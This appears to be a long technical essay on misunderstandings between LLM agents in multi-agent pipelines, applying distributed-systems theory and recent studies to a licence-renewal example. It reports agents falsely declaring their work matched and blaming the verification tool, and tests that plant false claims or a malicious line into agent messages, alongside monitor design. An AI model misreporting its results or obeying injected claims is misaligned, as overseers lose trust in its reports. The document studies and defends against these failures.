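If acknowledgements can get lost, each one might seem to need its own acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse a classic version of this problem. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with an enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

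General A sends a messenger to General B with the order "attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A would have the same doubt.

No number of messages is enough. Suppose a plan works once some smallest number of messages has arrived. The sender of the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack even if it didn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. *Common knowledge revisited* concludes that under any correct plan, neither general ever attacks.

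Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of levels of knowledge. When the first message arrives, B knows the plan. When the confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows. Each further message adds at most one level. A guaranteed joint attack requires "common knowledge", which means everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Most handoffs between agents need much less than this. Suppose the second agent writes, "I will renew if the total bill rises by no more than 5%. Is that right?" and waits for an answer. If the first agent's correction gets lost, the second agent keeps waiting and doesn't renew on the wrong terms. The licences might lapse, but a reminder can prevent that. The exchange can stop after a few messages because only one side acts and waiting is fairly safe. The theorem would matter more if two agents had to take irreversible steps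 at the same moment, such as cancelling one supplier and signing with another. Even then, real systems can achieve weaker forms of coordination that Halpern and Moses describe, such as a guarantee that both sides act within a certain time of each other.

The two licence agents could confirm the manager's sentence to each other indefinitely. Each would know the sentence, know that the other knew it, and so on, but they could still disagree about what "price" means. Halpern and Moses point out that a speaker who mentions "the president" assumes common knowledge of who that is. The manager makes the same kind of assumption about "price", and the agents cannot test it by confirming the words.

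They also argue that machines can safely act as if something were common knowledge, even when strictly speaking it isn't, as long as nothing the machines ever encounter contradicts the assumption. A pipeline can be consistent in this sense and still fail its principal. The licence agents, for example, could assume every year that they meant the same thing by "price" and never encounter a contradiction, even in the year when the company overpays.

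### Copies that vote

Replication is the standard defence against arbitrary faults. Several machines do the same work, and the system follows the majority. A system usually needs at least 3*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* arbitrary faults, so it needs four to tolerate one faulty machine and seven to tolerate two.

The rule follows from a simple count. Suppose there are *n* machines, of which up to *f* are faulty. Faulty machines may never answer, so a machine that collects answers can't wait for more than *n* − *f* of them. But the missing answers might come from correct machines that are merely slow, in which case all *f* faulty machines are among those that answered. That leaves *n* − 2*f* correct answers, and these outnumber the faulty ones only if

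*n* − 2*f* > *f*, which means *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

If one of three machines is faulty, the collector has to decide after two answers, which may contradict each other. With four machines, it gets three answers, at least two of which are correct.

A pipeline needs fewer copies if a trusted program waits for every vote and counts them. In that case 2*f* + 1 agents are enough, because *f* + 1 correct votes outnumber *f* wrong ones. *The Six Sigma Agent* uses the same number, and a trusted vote counter justifies it better than the comparison with crashes does.

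Both rules fail if every copy makes the same mistake. Suppose four agents decide on the licence renewal and all of them read "price" as the total bill. The system can tolerate one faulty agent, but all four are faulty. Using thirteen agents would raise the limit to four faults, but it wouldn't help if all thirteen shared the misreading.

The classical theory allows faulty machines to collude, as long as there are no more than *f* of them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) is therefore slightly inaccurate when it describes the theory as assuming that machines fail independently. Independence matters because it makes a small *f* plausible. In the earlier example of five voting agents, the vote removed most independent errors but none of the shared ones. He and Yu prove more generally that the probability of a shared error sets a minimum error rate that adding copies can't lower.

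He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on counting votes can guarantee a correct decision. In the licence case, for example, two managers could send the same sentence with the same figures, one meaning the total bill and the other the price per seat. The agents would see identical messages and could return identical votes, so any rule that only counts votes would give both managers the same decision, which would be wrong for one of them. He and Yu conclude that the system needs some other connection to the truth, such as an exact test of validity, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a measured limit on how many agents wrongly approve at once.

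With such a limit, a designer can choose how many approvals to require. Suppose one of ten agents may be hostile and up to four others may wrongly approve the same bad action. That action could get five approvals, so the system must require at least six. Suppose also that up to two of the nine honest agents may fail to approve a good action. Only seven approvals are then certain, so the threshold must be six or seven. If all nine honest agents could share a misreading, a bad action could get all ten approvals, and no threshold would be safe.

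The limit is hard to measure because it concerns rare events. He and Yu note that two groups of agents can have the same individual error rates and the same correlation between each pair, yet differ greatly in how often most of the group fails together. Their work is theoretical, and they outline how to measure the limit but do not measure it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* recommends mixing model families to reduce shared failures, but He and Yu count diversity as a benefit only if measurements show fewer shared failures.

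Agents may also be bad at running the voting procedure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents tried to agree on a number, with no reason to prefer one number over another. Larger groups agreed less often even when no agent was faulty, and a single arbitrarily faulty agent made agreement collapse. The agents ran on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so stronger ones may do better. But an ordinary program can count votes reliably, so there is little reason to leave this to agents.

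A program that combines agents' answers can tolerate as many faulty agents as theory predicts. The method in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) chose the correct answer with up to six faulty agents, its theoretical limit, but it could reach that limit only if the other agents' answers were good enough.

### Silent faults in ordinary computers

Ordinary computer systems also have faults that look like normal operation, and engineers have studied them with much better records than exist for agents.

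In a gray failure, a component seems to work but is partly broken. *Lecture 5 Failures*, from a university course, takes the term from a 2017 paper, *Gray Failure*, and mentions "differential observability", which means that some observers detect the fault and others don't. For example, a server may answer every heartbeat while the applications that use it get errors, so the health check misses a fault that the applications detect.

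This suggests checking a component's health through what its users observe instead of what it reports about itself. A pipeline could do that by having the third agent report on the second agent's work. But the third agent receives a valid approval, so it lacks the evidence of a fault that an application gets from an error.

In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) studied a fault that is harder to see, in which a system violates its guarantees to users but keeps running without any error. They examined 109 such failures in nine widely used systems, including databases and file stores. On average, these made up 39% of the failures sampled from each system.

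In one case, a coordination service called ZooKeeper was supposed to delete a temporary record when the program that created it disconnected. The program crashed, but the record stayed. Other programs read the record, treated the crashed program as available, and kept trying to connect to it.

Several of the findings bear on agents:

- In 73% of the cases, the system already had a test that covered the broken promise, but often without the conditions that triggered the failure. The licence pipeline would have the same problem if its tests used only renewals with an unchanged number of seats.
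- In 40% of the cases, the system kept the promise at first and broke it later. A single check at the start would have missed these failures, as it would miss goal drift.
- For 34 cases, users explained how they noticed the failure. In every one, they came across something odd elsewhere, such as an unexpected file, a strange log entry or an error in another request.

The last finding probably makes discovery look easier than it is, because the study could include only failures that somebody noticed. It also shows how much discovery depends on curious people who happen to look in the right place, and an unattended pipeline has no such people.

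Lou and colleagues built Oathkeeper, a tool that learns rules from past failures. Developers usually write a test for a bug after fixing it. Oathkeeper runs this test on the faulty and repaired versions, compares how they behave, and infers the rule that the faulty version broke. It then checks that rule in the running system. It caught six of seven later failures and slowed the systems by about 1.3%. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that caught 15 of 20 failures.

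This could work for agents too. Once somebody discovers the overpayment for the licence, comparing the bad run with a corrected one could produce the rule that the price per seat may rise by at most 5%. But somebody has to discover the first case without the tool's help.

*Disagreements between systems.* Tang and colleagues studied failures in which two systems each meet their own specification but interpret their interaction differently. These failures are the closest precedent for a misunderstanding between agents. They made up 11 of 55 incidents (20%) at Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services. Those 11 lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes.

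In one Google outage, a monitoring program that was no longer registered reported "0" for the resources that the company's user-identification service was using. A second system, which sets resource limits, took the zero as the expected load and cut the service's limit. The service failed and took YouTube and Gmail down with it. The zero arrived intact and in the right format, but the second system read missing data as no demand.

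In another case, a storage system used a file size of −1 to indicate that a file was compressed. The program reading the file required every size to be zero or more, so it stopped. This misunderstanding was easy to find because the program happened to check for negative numbers. If the storage system had used 0 instead, the program might have treated the file as empty and carried on.

Such failures are usually less silent than the licence case. Tang and colleagues collected 120 more from open-source software, and 74% of them showed up as crashes. The true share may be lower, since silent failures are less likely to be reported. But conventional programs tend to stop when they get input they can't handle, whereas a language model can produce a plausible response to almost anything.

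Tang and colleagues also count Mars Climate Orbiter as a classic example. It doesn't fully fit their definition, because the program that wrote pound-seconds had departed from its specification. They propose testing systems together before using them. When they did this with two data-processing systems, Spark and Hive, they found 15 new discrepancies.

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes individual processor cores at Google that passed their manufacturing tests but later made occasional errors, often with no symptom except a wrong result. The paper reports a few such cores per several thousand machines.

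SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* quotes a paper's example of a core that made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and the opposite mistake when decrypting it. The original data came back when the same core did both, but decrypting on another core produced gibberish.

An agent that checks its own decision could fail in the same way, because it would probably give "price" the same meaning both times.

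One solution for processors is to repeat some calculations on another core. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a system called Orthrus. One core devoted to checking caught 87% of the errors they planted, and four cores caught 96%. This works because faulty cores are rare, so the second core is almost certainly healthy. A second copy of a language model has the same tendencies as the first, so it is a much weaker check.

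### How far the comparison holds

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that agents are like networked computers in that they have only partial information, work at the same time, communicate by messages and make errors. The researchers gave sets of 20 coding tasks to teams of one to five agents. Some teams had tasks assigned to each agent, and others divided the work themselves.

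The teams behaved much as distributed-systems theory predicts. Extra agents helped most when the tasks didn't depend on each other. Teams that divided their own work had more conflicts, including agents silently overwriting each other's files. They had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. But the teams that divided their own work coped better with slow members, because a faster agent could take over unfinished work.

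This is good evidence that the comparison works for scheduling and shared files, but weaker evidence that it works for misreadings. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that natural-language messages can be ambiguous and that agents can make errors about meaning, and they leave fault tolerance to future work.

One difficulty is comparing outputs. A third program can compare the results of two correct copies of a payroll program because they are identical, but two agents that each summarize a contract will write different texts, and somebody has to judge whether the texts mean the same thing. In their model, He and Yu assume a fixed procedure that gives equivalent outcomes the same label, and they say that each application has to justify this assumption. It is easy to justify when the outcome is "renew" or "don't renew", but matching decisions can still hide different readings, as with the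 earlier offer of 185 seats at $103.

Natural-language tasks also often have no specification, but programs can lack one too. Lou, Jing and Huang found that 13% of the broken promises had never been written down, and that most of the others were in documents meant for people, which no program could check. Tang and colleagues' cases show that even two complete specifications can be incompatible. Engineers have therefore also had to deal with unclear meanings, though usually over a narrower range than a manager's e-mail allows.

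### Better coordination or better reasoning?

Supporters of coordination engineering think that the structure around agents matters more than the agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) argues that designers should specify separately who sends messages to whom, who decides, and how the system combines answers. It cites Cemri and colleagues' analysis of failed agent teams, which attributed most failures to specification and coordination. That analysis is weaker support than it appears, because those categories include faults within a single agent.

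Nechepurenko and Shuvalov draw on the older theory of distributed systems but name three ways in which agents break its assumptions. An agent may answer the same input differently each time, its messages have no guaranteed format, and their meaning can shift over several exchanges without an error at any single step.

One experiment compared five arrangements of agents on 100 questions from a prediction market, using the same model (Claude Opus 4.6) and the same tools. This is a fairer comparison than most, since teams often beat single agents because they have more information. Three of the researchers' five predictions about the arrangements were correct. But the differences between pairs of arrangements weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment doesn't yet show that the arrangement matters much.

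Meiklejohn (2026) gives the opposing argument in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*. He summarises Silo-Bench, a study in which agents had to combine scattered information to solve 30 kinds of problem. They chose sensible ways to communicate and exchanged the right information, but failed to combine it into a correct answer. Better message passing can't fix that, and his advice is to "fix the reasoning first".

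Other results suggest the opposite. In Anthropic's experiment with scattered facts, groups often failed at choices that a single agent with all the facts got right. Meiklejohn himself thinks that failures between agents need structural solutions, because better prompts don't teach an agent what other agents need to know. He also reports a study in which GPT-5 scored 6.3% on robustness, against 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3, when its instructions told it to trust another agent unconditionally. He attributes this to GPT-5's stricter obedience, so a more capable model isn't always safer in a badly designed pipeline.

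The licence case needs both better reasoning and coordination. With better reasoning, the second agent might notice that "price" has two meanings. To coordinate, it would then need a way to ask someone who knows and a rule that stops it from renewing before the answer arrives.

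## Checking meaning at the handoff

The best time to find out what "price" means is when the second agent receives the task, before it has committed the company to anything. Five kinds of check could run at that point. The table shows how each would perform on the licence renewal if the first agent knows that the manager meant the price per seat.

| Check | What it compares | Main cost | Result on the licence renewal |
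|---|---|---|---|
| Format validation | The message and its required structure | Almost none | Passes the misreading |
| Contract with units, scope and limits | The decision and a written rule | Writing the rule | Catches it if "per seat" is in the rule |
| Verbatim read-back | The sender's words and the receiver's repetition | One short message | Passes the misreading |
| Read-back of consequences | The receiver's plan and the sender's expectation | One message and some arithmetic | Exposes it to a sender who does the arithmetic |
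| Discriminating question | Both sides' answers about a chosen case | Finding a second reading | Exposes it if somebody thinks of both readings |

### Typed fields

A typed message has named fields, and each field must hold a certain kind of value. In the licence pipeline, a field called "maximum price increase" might require a number between 0 and 1. The first agent enters 0.05, a program accepts it, and the second agent applies the 5% limit to the total bill. The program would catch a missing value or the entry "five per cent", but it can't detect this misunderstanding because both readings of "price" produce the same valid message.

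*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much structure helps. One agent read a request, then briefed two worker agents and a fourth agent that made the final decision. The 48 invented tasks concerned access rights, finance approvals and new vendors. Each request mixed two mandatory requirements with background sentences and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small model, when nobody was attacking the system.

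| Handoff | Correct decision | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Typed fields | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Typed fields, checked by a second model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Contract, checked by a program | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Contract with the correct rules supplied | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

Typed fields prevented only three more bad decisions than free text did. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) also compared free-text summaries with a typed format. The typed format wasn't reliably better at stopping agents from leaking private information, according to Chen and colleagues.

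### Contracts

A handoff contract states what a typed field leaves open. For the licences it could contain:

- *Measure*: price per seat, in US dollars
- *Limit*: $105
- *Scope*: every seat in this renewal
- *Above the limit*: stop and ask the purchasing manager

A program can compare the vendor's offer with these terms, and it would block the renewal at $112.

In the experiment, the first agent wrote each requirement twice, once as an exact quotation from the request and once as a condition that a program could evaluate. The program discarded any item whose quotation wasn't in the request and tested the final decision against the remaining conditions. If the decision failed a condition, the deciding agent had one chance to correct it before the pipeline stopped.

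With Qwen3-8B, contracts cut bad decisions from 27 to 7, but raised correct ones only from 21 to 23. Most of the improvement came from refusing to decide. This is still useful if a person can take over the refused cases.

The remaining errors arose when the first agent wrote the contract. It captured about 85% of the requirements correctly, and no bad decisions got through when the researchers supplied the right conditions. In the licence case, an agent could quote "unless the price rises by more than 5%" exactly but write the condition as "total bill at most $21,000". The program would approve the renewal because the quotation is genuine and the condition is valid.

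Contracts may also be harmful when the agents already make few mistakes. With gpt-oss-20b, bad decisions rose from 1 in 36 with typed fields to 4 in 36 with signed contracts, and with gemma-4-12b they rose from 3 to 6. These counts are too small to be conclusive, but unsigned contracts also cut gpt-oss-20b's correct decisions by 33 percentage points, which is stronger evidence of harm. A plausible reason is that translating a requirement into a formal condition gives the agent another chance to get it wrong.

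A cryptographic signature lets the receiver detect changes made to a contract in transit. It stopped every attempt to make such changes, but it also protects a contract based on a wrong reading. When the researchers added one malicious line before the first agent wrote and signed the contract, bad decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b.

A contract also has to reach the agent that does the work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a coordinator that has the exact field names a program must use but explains the task to a coding agent in its own words. If the paraphrase drops a name, the coding agent can't recover it. Software should therefore attach the contract unchanged instead of relying on each agent to summarise it.

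Other papers propose broader contracts. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026), an agent that delegates the extraction of quarterly revenue figures could set a token budget and a deadline and require an explicit failure if the figures are missing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition", which requires tasks to be designed so that their results can be verified. Both are design proposals and don't show that contracts prevent misreadings. The revenue contract would also leave "revenue" undefined, so the two agents could still interpret it differently.

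### Repeating the words

In a verbatim read-back, the receiver repeats the message and the sender listens for differences. Pilots do this with a controller's instructions. If the controller says "four thousand feet" and the pilot repeats "five thousand," the controller can catch the error. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) gives a language model a list of read-back errors to look for, including a wrong altitude, a missing runway, the wrong aircraft and a dropped condition.

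The licence agents would pass a check that only asked them to repeat the message, because both can repeat the manager's sentence and still disagree about what "price" means. Like an acknowledgement in a computer network, the repetition shows only that the message arrived.

Read-back suits speech because people mishear each other. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* cites an analysis of surgical claims in which spoken communication accounted for about 85% of harmful events involving a communication breakdown, and written communication for 4%. These figures don't show that writing is safer, because surgical teams talk a lot. Agents exchange text that nearly always arrives intact, so they have less to gain from repeating it.

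People also skip the step. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, trauma teams used closed-loop communication, in which the receiver confirms the order, for 111 of 151 medication orders and 13 of 21 blood orders. The study was prompted by an earlier accident in which a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood after an incomplete spoken order. Repeating that order word for word would have left it incomplete, so the receiver would also have had to ask for what was missing.

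Read-back sometimes fails in aviation too, when a pilot repeats a wrong value and the controller doesn't notice. Errors become more common as instructions get more complex, so an agent that passes on a long brief should ask the receiver to confirm the few terms that decide the outcome.

### Stating the consequences

The second agent could instead write, "I will renew if the total is at most $21,000." The first agent has the limit of $105 a seat, so it multiplies that by 185 seats, gets $19,425 and detects the mismatch.

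This works less well if the first agent is careless. For last year's 200 seats, $21,000 is the right limit on either reading, so if the first agent still assumes 200 seats, it would find the figure correct and confirm it. The second agent could make the mismatch harder to miss by adding, "For 185 seats, that is up to $113.51 each." It should give both the total and the per-seat price because it doesn't know which one the manager cares about.

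The second agent also has to wait for the reply and then do what it promised. Drifting agents sometimes stated the right goal and then failed to pursue it. A program should therefore compare the final contract with the confirmed limit.

Read-back of consequences between agents has been proposed but not directly tested. It is meant to show the sender what the receiver's interpretation would lead to, but nobody has measured how often a sending agent would notice a misunderstanding.

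### Asking about a case where the readings differ

A discriminating question presents a case in which two readings lead to different answers, like the practice offer of 185 seats at $112 described earlier. For *n* seats this year, against 200 last year, the two readings disagree when the price per seat lies between

$105 and $105 × 200 / *n*.

The range widens as the number of seats falls, and at 100 seats it reaches $210. The first agent could therefore ask, "Would you renew 100 seats at $200 each?" The total bill would be the same as last year, but the price per seat would have doubled. A "yes" would make the misreading obvious even to a sender that barely checks the arithmetic.

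The hard part is thinking of the second interpretation. In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for questions about databases. One agent states the most likely interpretation, and another receives it and looks for a different one that the wording also supports. The system turns both into database queries and runs them. If the results differ, it shows them to the user and asks which interpretation is right.

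In one example, a user requests "$150 wellness programs and day spas". The database returns two results if the price applies to both, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. A user who sees both lists can choose between them without analysing the grammar.

Yin and colleagues tested the system on 440 questions, of which 131 were ambiguous. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and access to the database's structure but not its contents, it found exactly the right set of interpretations for 46%. It missed some interpretations a person might notice. For a question about the experience a job requires, it used the column for minimum years and overlooked the one for preferred years. The study didn't test whether users found the questions helpful.

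The system also discards a second interpretation if it gives the same result on the current data. This is sensible for a single database query, because the user gets the right answer either way. But a licence pipeline reuses its interpretation every year. If it checked only an offer for 200 seats, it would discard an interpretation that gives a different result when the number changes. It should test invented offers as well as the current one.

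*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test how models interpret a message. Five models read the same 6,629 factual questions and chose what each question asked for: the intended task, a similar one, or "none of these/unclear". For "Who designed this building?", the intended task is to name a person, not a profession. The models chose wrongly between 1.7% and 10.7% of the time.

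These rates are an imperfect measure of misreading. Much of the worst model's excess error came from choosing whichever option was listed last. A wrong choice also barely predicted a wrong answer when the model did the task separately. On five of the six datasets, the rate of wrong answers after a wrong choice was within five points of the rate after a right one. Asking the second agent whether it would renew a particular offer is probably better than asking it to choose a definition of "price", because the first question is closer to the decision it will make.

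The same study suggests an even simpler remedy, which is to have a model rewrite the messages with guidance about what tends to cause misreadings. This reduced wrong choices from 4.16% to 2.31%, while ordinary rewriting reduced them to 3.85%. In 97% of the messages that changed, the rewrite kept the question and added a line about the required output. Knowing which model would receive the message made almost no difference. Adding the words "per seat" would serve a similar purpose and remove the need for a question.

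### Do checks slow the pipeline too much?

Checks vary widely in the time and tokens they use. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a program checked contracts in microseconds. Writing the contracts raised token use by 22% over typed fields, while using a second model as the checker raised it by 52%. In runs with misleading tool results, the program caught 79% of 61 bad decisions and the model caught 59%.

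The database system took about 40 seconds per question to search for rival interpretations, and more than half of that time was spent looking for alternatives. Ten handoffs in a row would add nearly seven minutes. That would be too slow for a customer waiting in a chat, though it hardly matters for an annual contract.

Giving trial tasks more often doesn't necessarily help. In one of the tests by Yang and colleagues, the sender could give the receiver a trial task to learn which model the receiver was, and then choose its wording accordingly. Giving the trial task in 18% of cases reduced wrong choices from 3.84% to 3.79%, while giving it every time reduced them to 3.80%.

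A pipeline could therefore limit questions to cases where two readings lead to different actions and a mistake would be expensive. Suppose a question takes $5 of the manager's time and the misreading would cost $1,295. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of that loss exceeds about 0.4%, or one in 260.

Checks can also save time by preventing repeated work. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* reports that closed-loop communication is associated with faster, more efficient work during resuscitation. This is only a correlation among people working in noisy rooms, so it shows little about agents.

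### Confirming by habit

An agent might learn that replying "confirmed" lets the work continue. *PARLEY* (2026) gives an example in which two agents had to make their grids identical. When a tool reported one remaining difference, both agents declared that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed "an error in the verification system".

Telling agents to confirm more may produce more confirmations without better understanding. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) summarises earlier research in which prompting models to build common ground made them do so more often, but improved their agreement with human behaviour only minimally at best. In another study it summarises, agents violated constraints less often when those constraints stayed pinned in place while software compressed the rest of their context.

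*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that people, too, may rubber-stamp a recommendation that an agent presents confidently, and that confirming every action can remove the benefit of delegating. If every renewal goes to the manager, the manager may therefore sign them without checking them.

Two questions with opposite correct answers can expose an agent that agrees to everything.

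| How the receiver decides | 185 seats at $112 | 210 seats at $104 |
|---|---|---|
| By the price per seat | No | Yes |
| By the total bill | Yes | No |
| Agrees to everything | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses everything | No | No |

A receiver could still give the right pair of answers by luck or for another reason, so a pipeline that relies on this test should vary the offers. It should also have a program, not another agent, compare the answers with the expected ones.

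### When the sender is wrong too

If the first agent also thinks that "price" means the total bill, it will confirm the $21,000 limit and expect the wrong answers to both questions, so every check between the two agents will pass. Somebody who knows what the manager meant has to supply the rule, most obviously the manager. The manager could approve "price per seat, at most 5% above last year" once, and the pipeline could reuse that rule until the policy changes.

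*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that when several situations look identical to an agent, it can be sure of acting correctly only if at least one action is right in all of them. If *k* situations look the same and each needs a different action, no strategy can guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*. More reasoning, discussion or voting can't change this, because none of it shows which situation the agent is in.

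The second licence agent is in this position at $112 a seat, where the two meanings of "price" call for different decisions. Pausing to ask is acceptable under either meaning, so the agent can ask instead of guessing, and the theorem shows when it needs to.

Heng tested whether GPT-6 Sol could identify the current version of a shared setting from 40 logs in which three teams changed, reverted and restored it. The model was right every time when the log showed the last event. Without that event, three answers were equally possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, close to the 13 expected by chance. Neither a second agent acting as verifier nor a vote among five answers helped. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

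The scores are low because of how the test hides the answer, but the models' reactions are informative. GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to about 0.4, which gave some warning. In a follow-up, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly assumed in 76 of 80 tasks that the hidden event had changed nothing.

Sometimes a team of agents has the information it needs, but the agents' messages leave it out. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. Each can honestly report a 50% chance that the connectors match. Combining these reports doesn't show whether they do, so the agents need to tell each other the connector types.

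### When every pair agrees and the whole is wrong

Agents can also have all the necessary information, pass every check in pairs, and still produce an impossible plan. Suppose that three agents schedule an installer, a trainer and an auditor for Monday or Tuesday:

- The installer and the trainer must come on the same day.
- The trainer and the auditor must come on the same day.
- The installer and the auditor must come on different days.

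Any two of these rules can hold together, but all three can't, because the first two put everyone on the same day. If each pair of agents checks only whether it could satisfy its own rule, all three pairs will report success. Heng gives the same puzzle in abstract form and notes that the agents would find the conflict if they compared the days they had chosen.

A similar error can build up when agents translate a value through several units and back to the first. A design agent converts a beam's length from 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres. A fabrication agent converts that to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches. A cost agent converts 40 inches back to 1.016 metres. Each step looks plausible, but the recorded length has grown by 1.6 centimetres.

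Checking agents in pairs is enough to ensure that they are all consistent when the overlaps in their shared information form a chain or another tree, but it can fail when the overlaps form a loop. Heng applies this older result from database theory to agents. The licence pipeline is a chain, so agreement at each handoff makes its four agents consistent with each other, but they could still all misread "price" as the total bill.

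The proposed remedy is to give some component, such as ordinary software around the agents, the missing information and the power to refuse an invalid action. In one test, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 command runs. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five trials. When teams could see the running total, the median number of runs fell from 70 to 29, but they still exceeded the limit in four of five trials. The violations stopped when the software refused the 21st run, and also when each agent had a fixed share of the 20 runs.

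The table shows this result with three others.

| Task | Missing element | Failures without it | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the current setting | The last event in the log | 23 to 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Stay within 20 command runs | Software that enforces the total | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Merge links between vocabularies | A check of the whole network | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Notice that a completed change was undone | A monitor that remembers the change | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

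In the vocabulary task, separate agents decided which entries in two vocabularies meant the same thing. Checks on pairs of vocabularies found none of the nine conflicts. A check of the whole network found all nine, but the repair deleted 47 links to resolve them and made the result slightly less accurate overall. A single agent that saw all the vocabularies left no conflicts, so splitting the work had created them.

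Conflicts of this kind also occur outside the experiments. Heng found chains of "same as" links that joined two supposedly distinct entries in 23 of 45 public networks from 2018 to 2024. These chains suggest errors but don't confirm them, because the vocabularies may contain true duplicates.

The other five studies are less relevant to handoffs. Four are tests without language models, and one reanalyses earlier runs. In two of the four, ordinary tools that already tracked the necessary information did as well as the new software, so a company may need only a shared ledger or a version number. The tests with agents are small, and most used planted or constructed failures. They show that the remedy works when such a failure occurs, but not how often failures occur in practice.

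The component also has to hold the right information. In an earlier version of the command-run test, the software counted one quantity while the task's grader counted another. Teams with this protection fully succeeded in 1 of 9 runs, the same as teams without it. Similarly, a program that limits the total bill to $21,000 would work as designed and still approve the licence renewal.

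## Monitoring a whole run, and measuring what the monitor misses

A program that limits the total bill approves the renewal because it checks the contract against the second agent's interpretation. A monitor that has access to the whole run can, for example, compare the signed contract with the manager's original sentence. The monitor also needs testing, because when nobody complains, a monitor that misses every misunderstanding reports the same thing as one watching a pipeline that has none.

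### Comparing the final action with the request

A monitor could read only the original request and the final action. For the licence renewal, it would get the manager's sentence, last year's bill and the signed contract for 185 seats at $112. It wouldn't see the words "renewed within the cap", so it would interpret "price" without the second agent's influence. It might still take "price" to mean the total bill, but it would have a fresh chance to notice the ambiguity.

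There is some evidence that returning to the request helps. In one test in *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) replaced true statements in agents' messages with plausible false ones. Of the tasks it could complete without such faults, a team of coding agents still completed only 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 comparing messages with the original task specification, which agents could find in a shared message pool.

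A direct copy of the evidence can also help the agent that makes the final decision. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed, delayed or altered messages in teams arranged in three ways. After a fault, about 3% of tasks succeeded when the evidence had only one route to the final decision, compared with 53% when the worker agent also sent its evidence straight to the final agent. Nearly all of this gain came from faults in the last handoff, where the design kept the direct copy intact. If the worker had misread the request, both copies would have contained the mistake.

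### Comparing reports with the actual state

A monitor can also check agents' reports against files, databases and schedules. In the personal-assistant system Wu studied, one weekly job marked its model call as successful in a status file even when the call had failed. Another job passed its tests and appeared in the list of active jobs but never ran, because nobody had added it to the machine's schedule. Because a job that never runs leaves no log to search, Wu added a program that compares the list of jobs with the schedule at every audit.

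Such a program has to distinguish finding nothing from having no permission to look. While a backup was failing for 60 days, the operating system silently denied the diagnostic tools access. They returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu also found that a monitor shouldn't repair what it checks. An audit that automatically corrected the schedule created the same duplicate entry three times.

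In the licence case, the contract database would show 185 seats at $112, as the agents recorded. This kind of check finds false reports, but the second agent's report would pass because it was true under that agent's reading.

### Tracing each claim to its source

Xie and colleagues, whose model of spreading errors appeared earlier, also built a defence against them. Their "lineage layer" is software that intercepts every message between agents and splits it into single claims. It keeps a graph of earlier claims, their sources and their connections, and compares each new claim with the ones it has already confirmed:

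- *Green*: the claim follows from confirmed claims, so the layer passes it on.
- *Red*: the claim contradicts a confirmed one. The layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence.
- *Yellow*: the confirmed claims neither support nor contradict it.

The layer handles yellow claims differently in each mode. The fast mode passes them on with a warning, the balanced mode verifies those from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strict mode verifies them all. To verify a claim, the layer searches a knowledge base and uses a language model to judge the result. Unverified claims can circulate, but the layer doesn't use them to confirm later claims.

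Xie and colleagues tested the layer by planting false claims in three agent frameworks. They stated some plainly and disguised others as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table gives averages across these tests.

| Defence | Final result free of the planted claim | Final result free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
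| A guard checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
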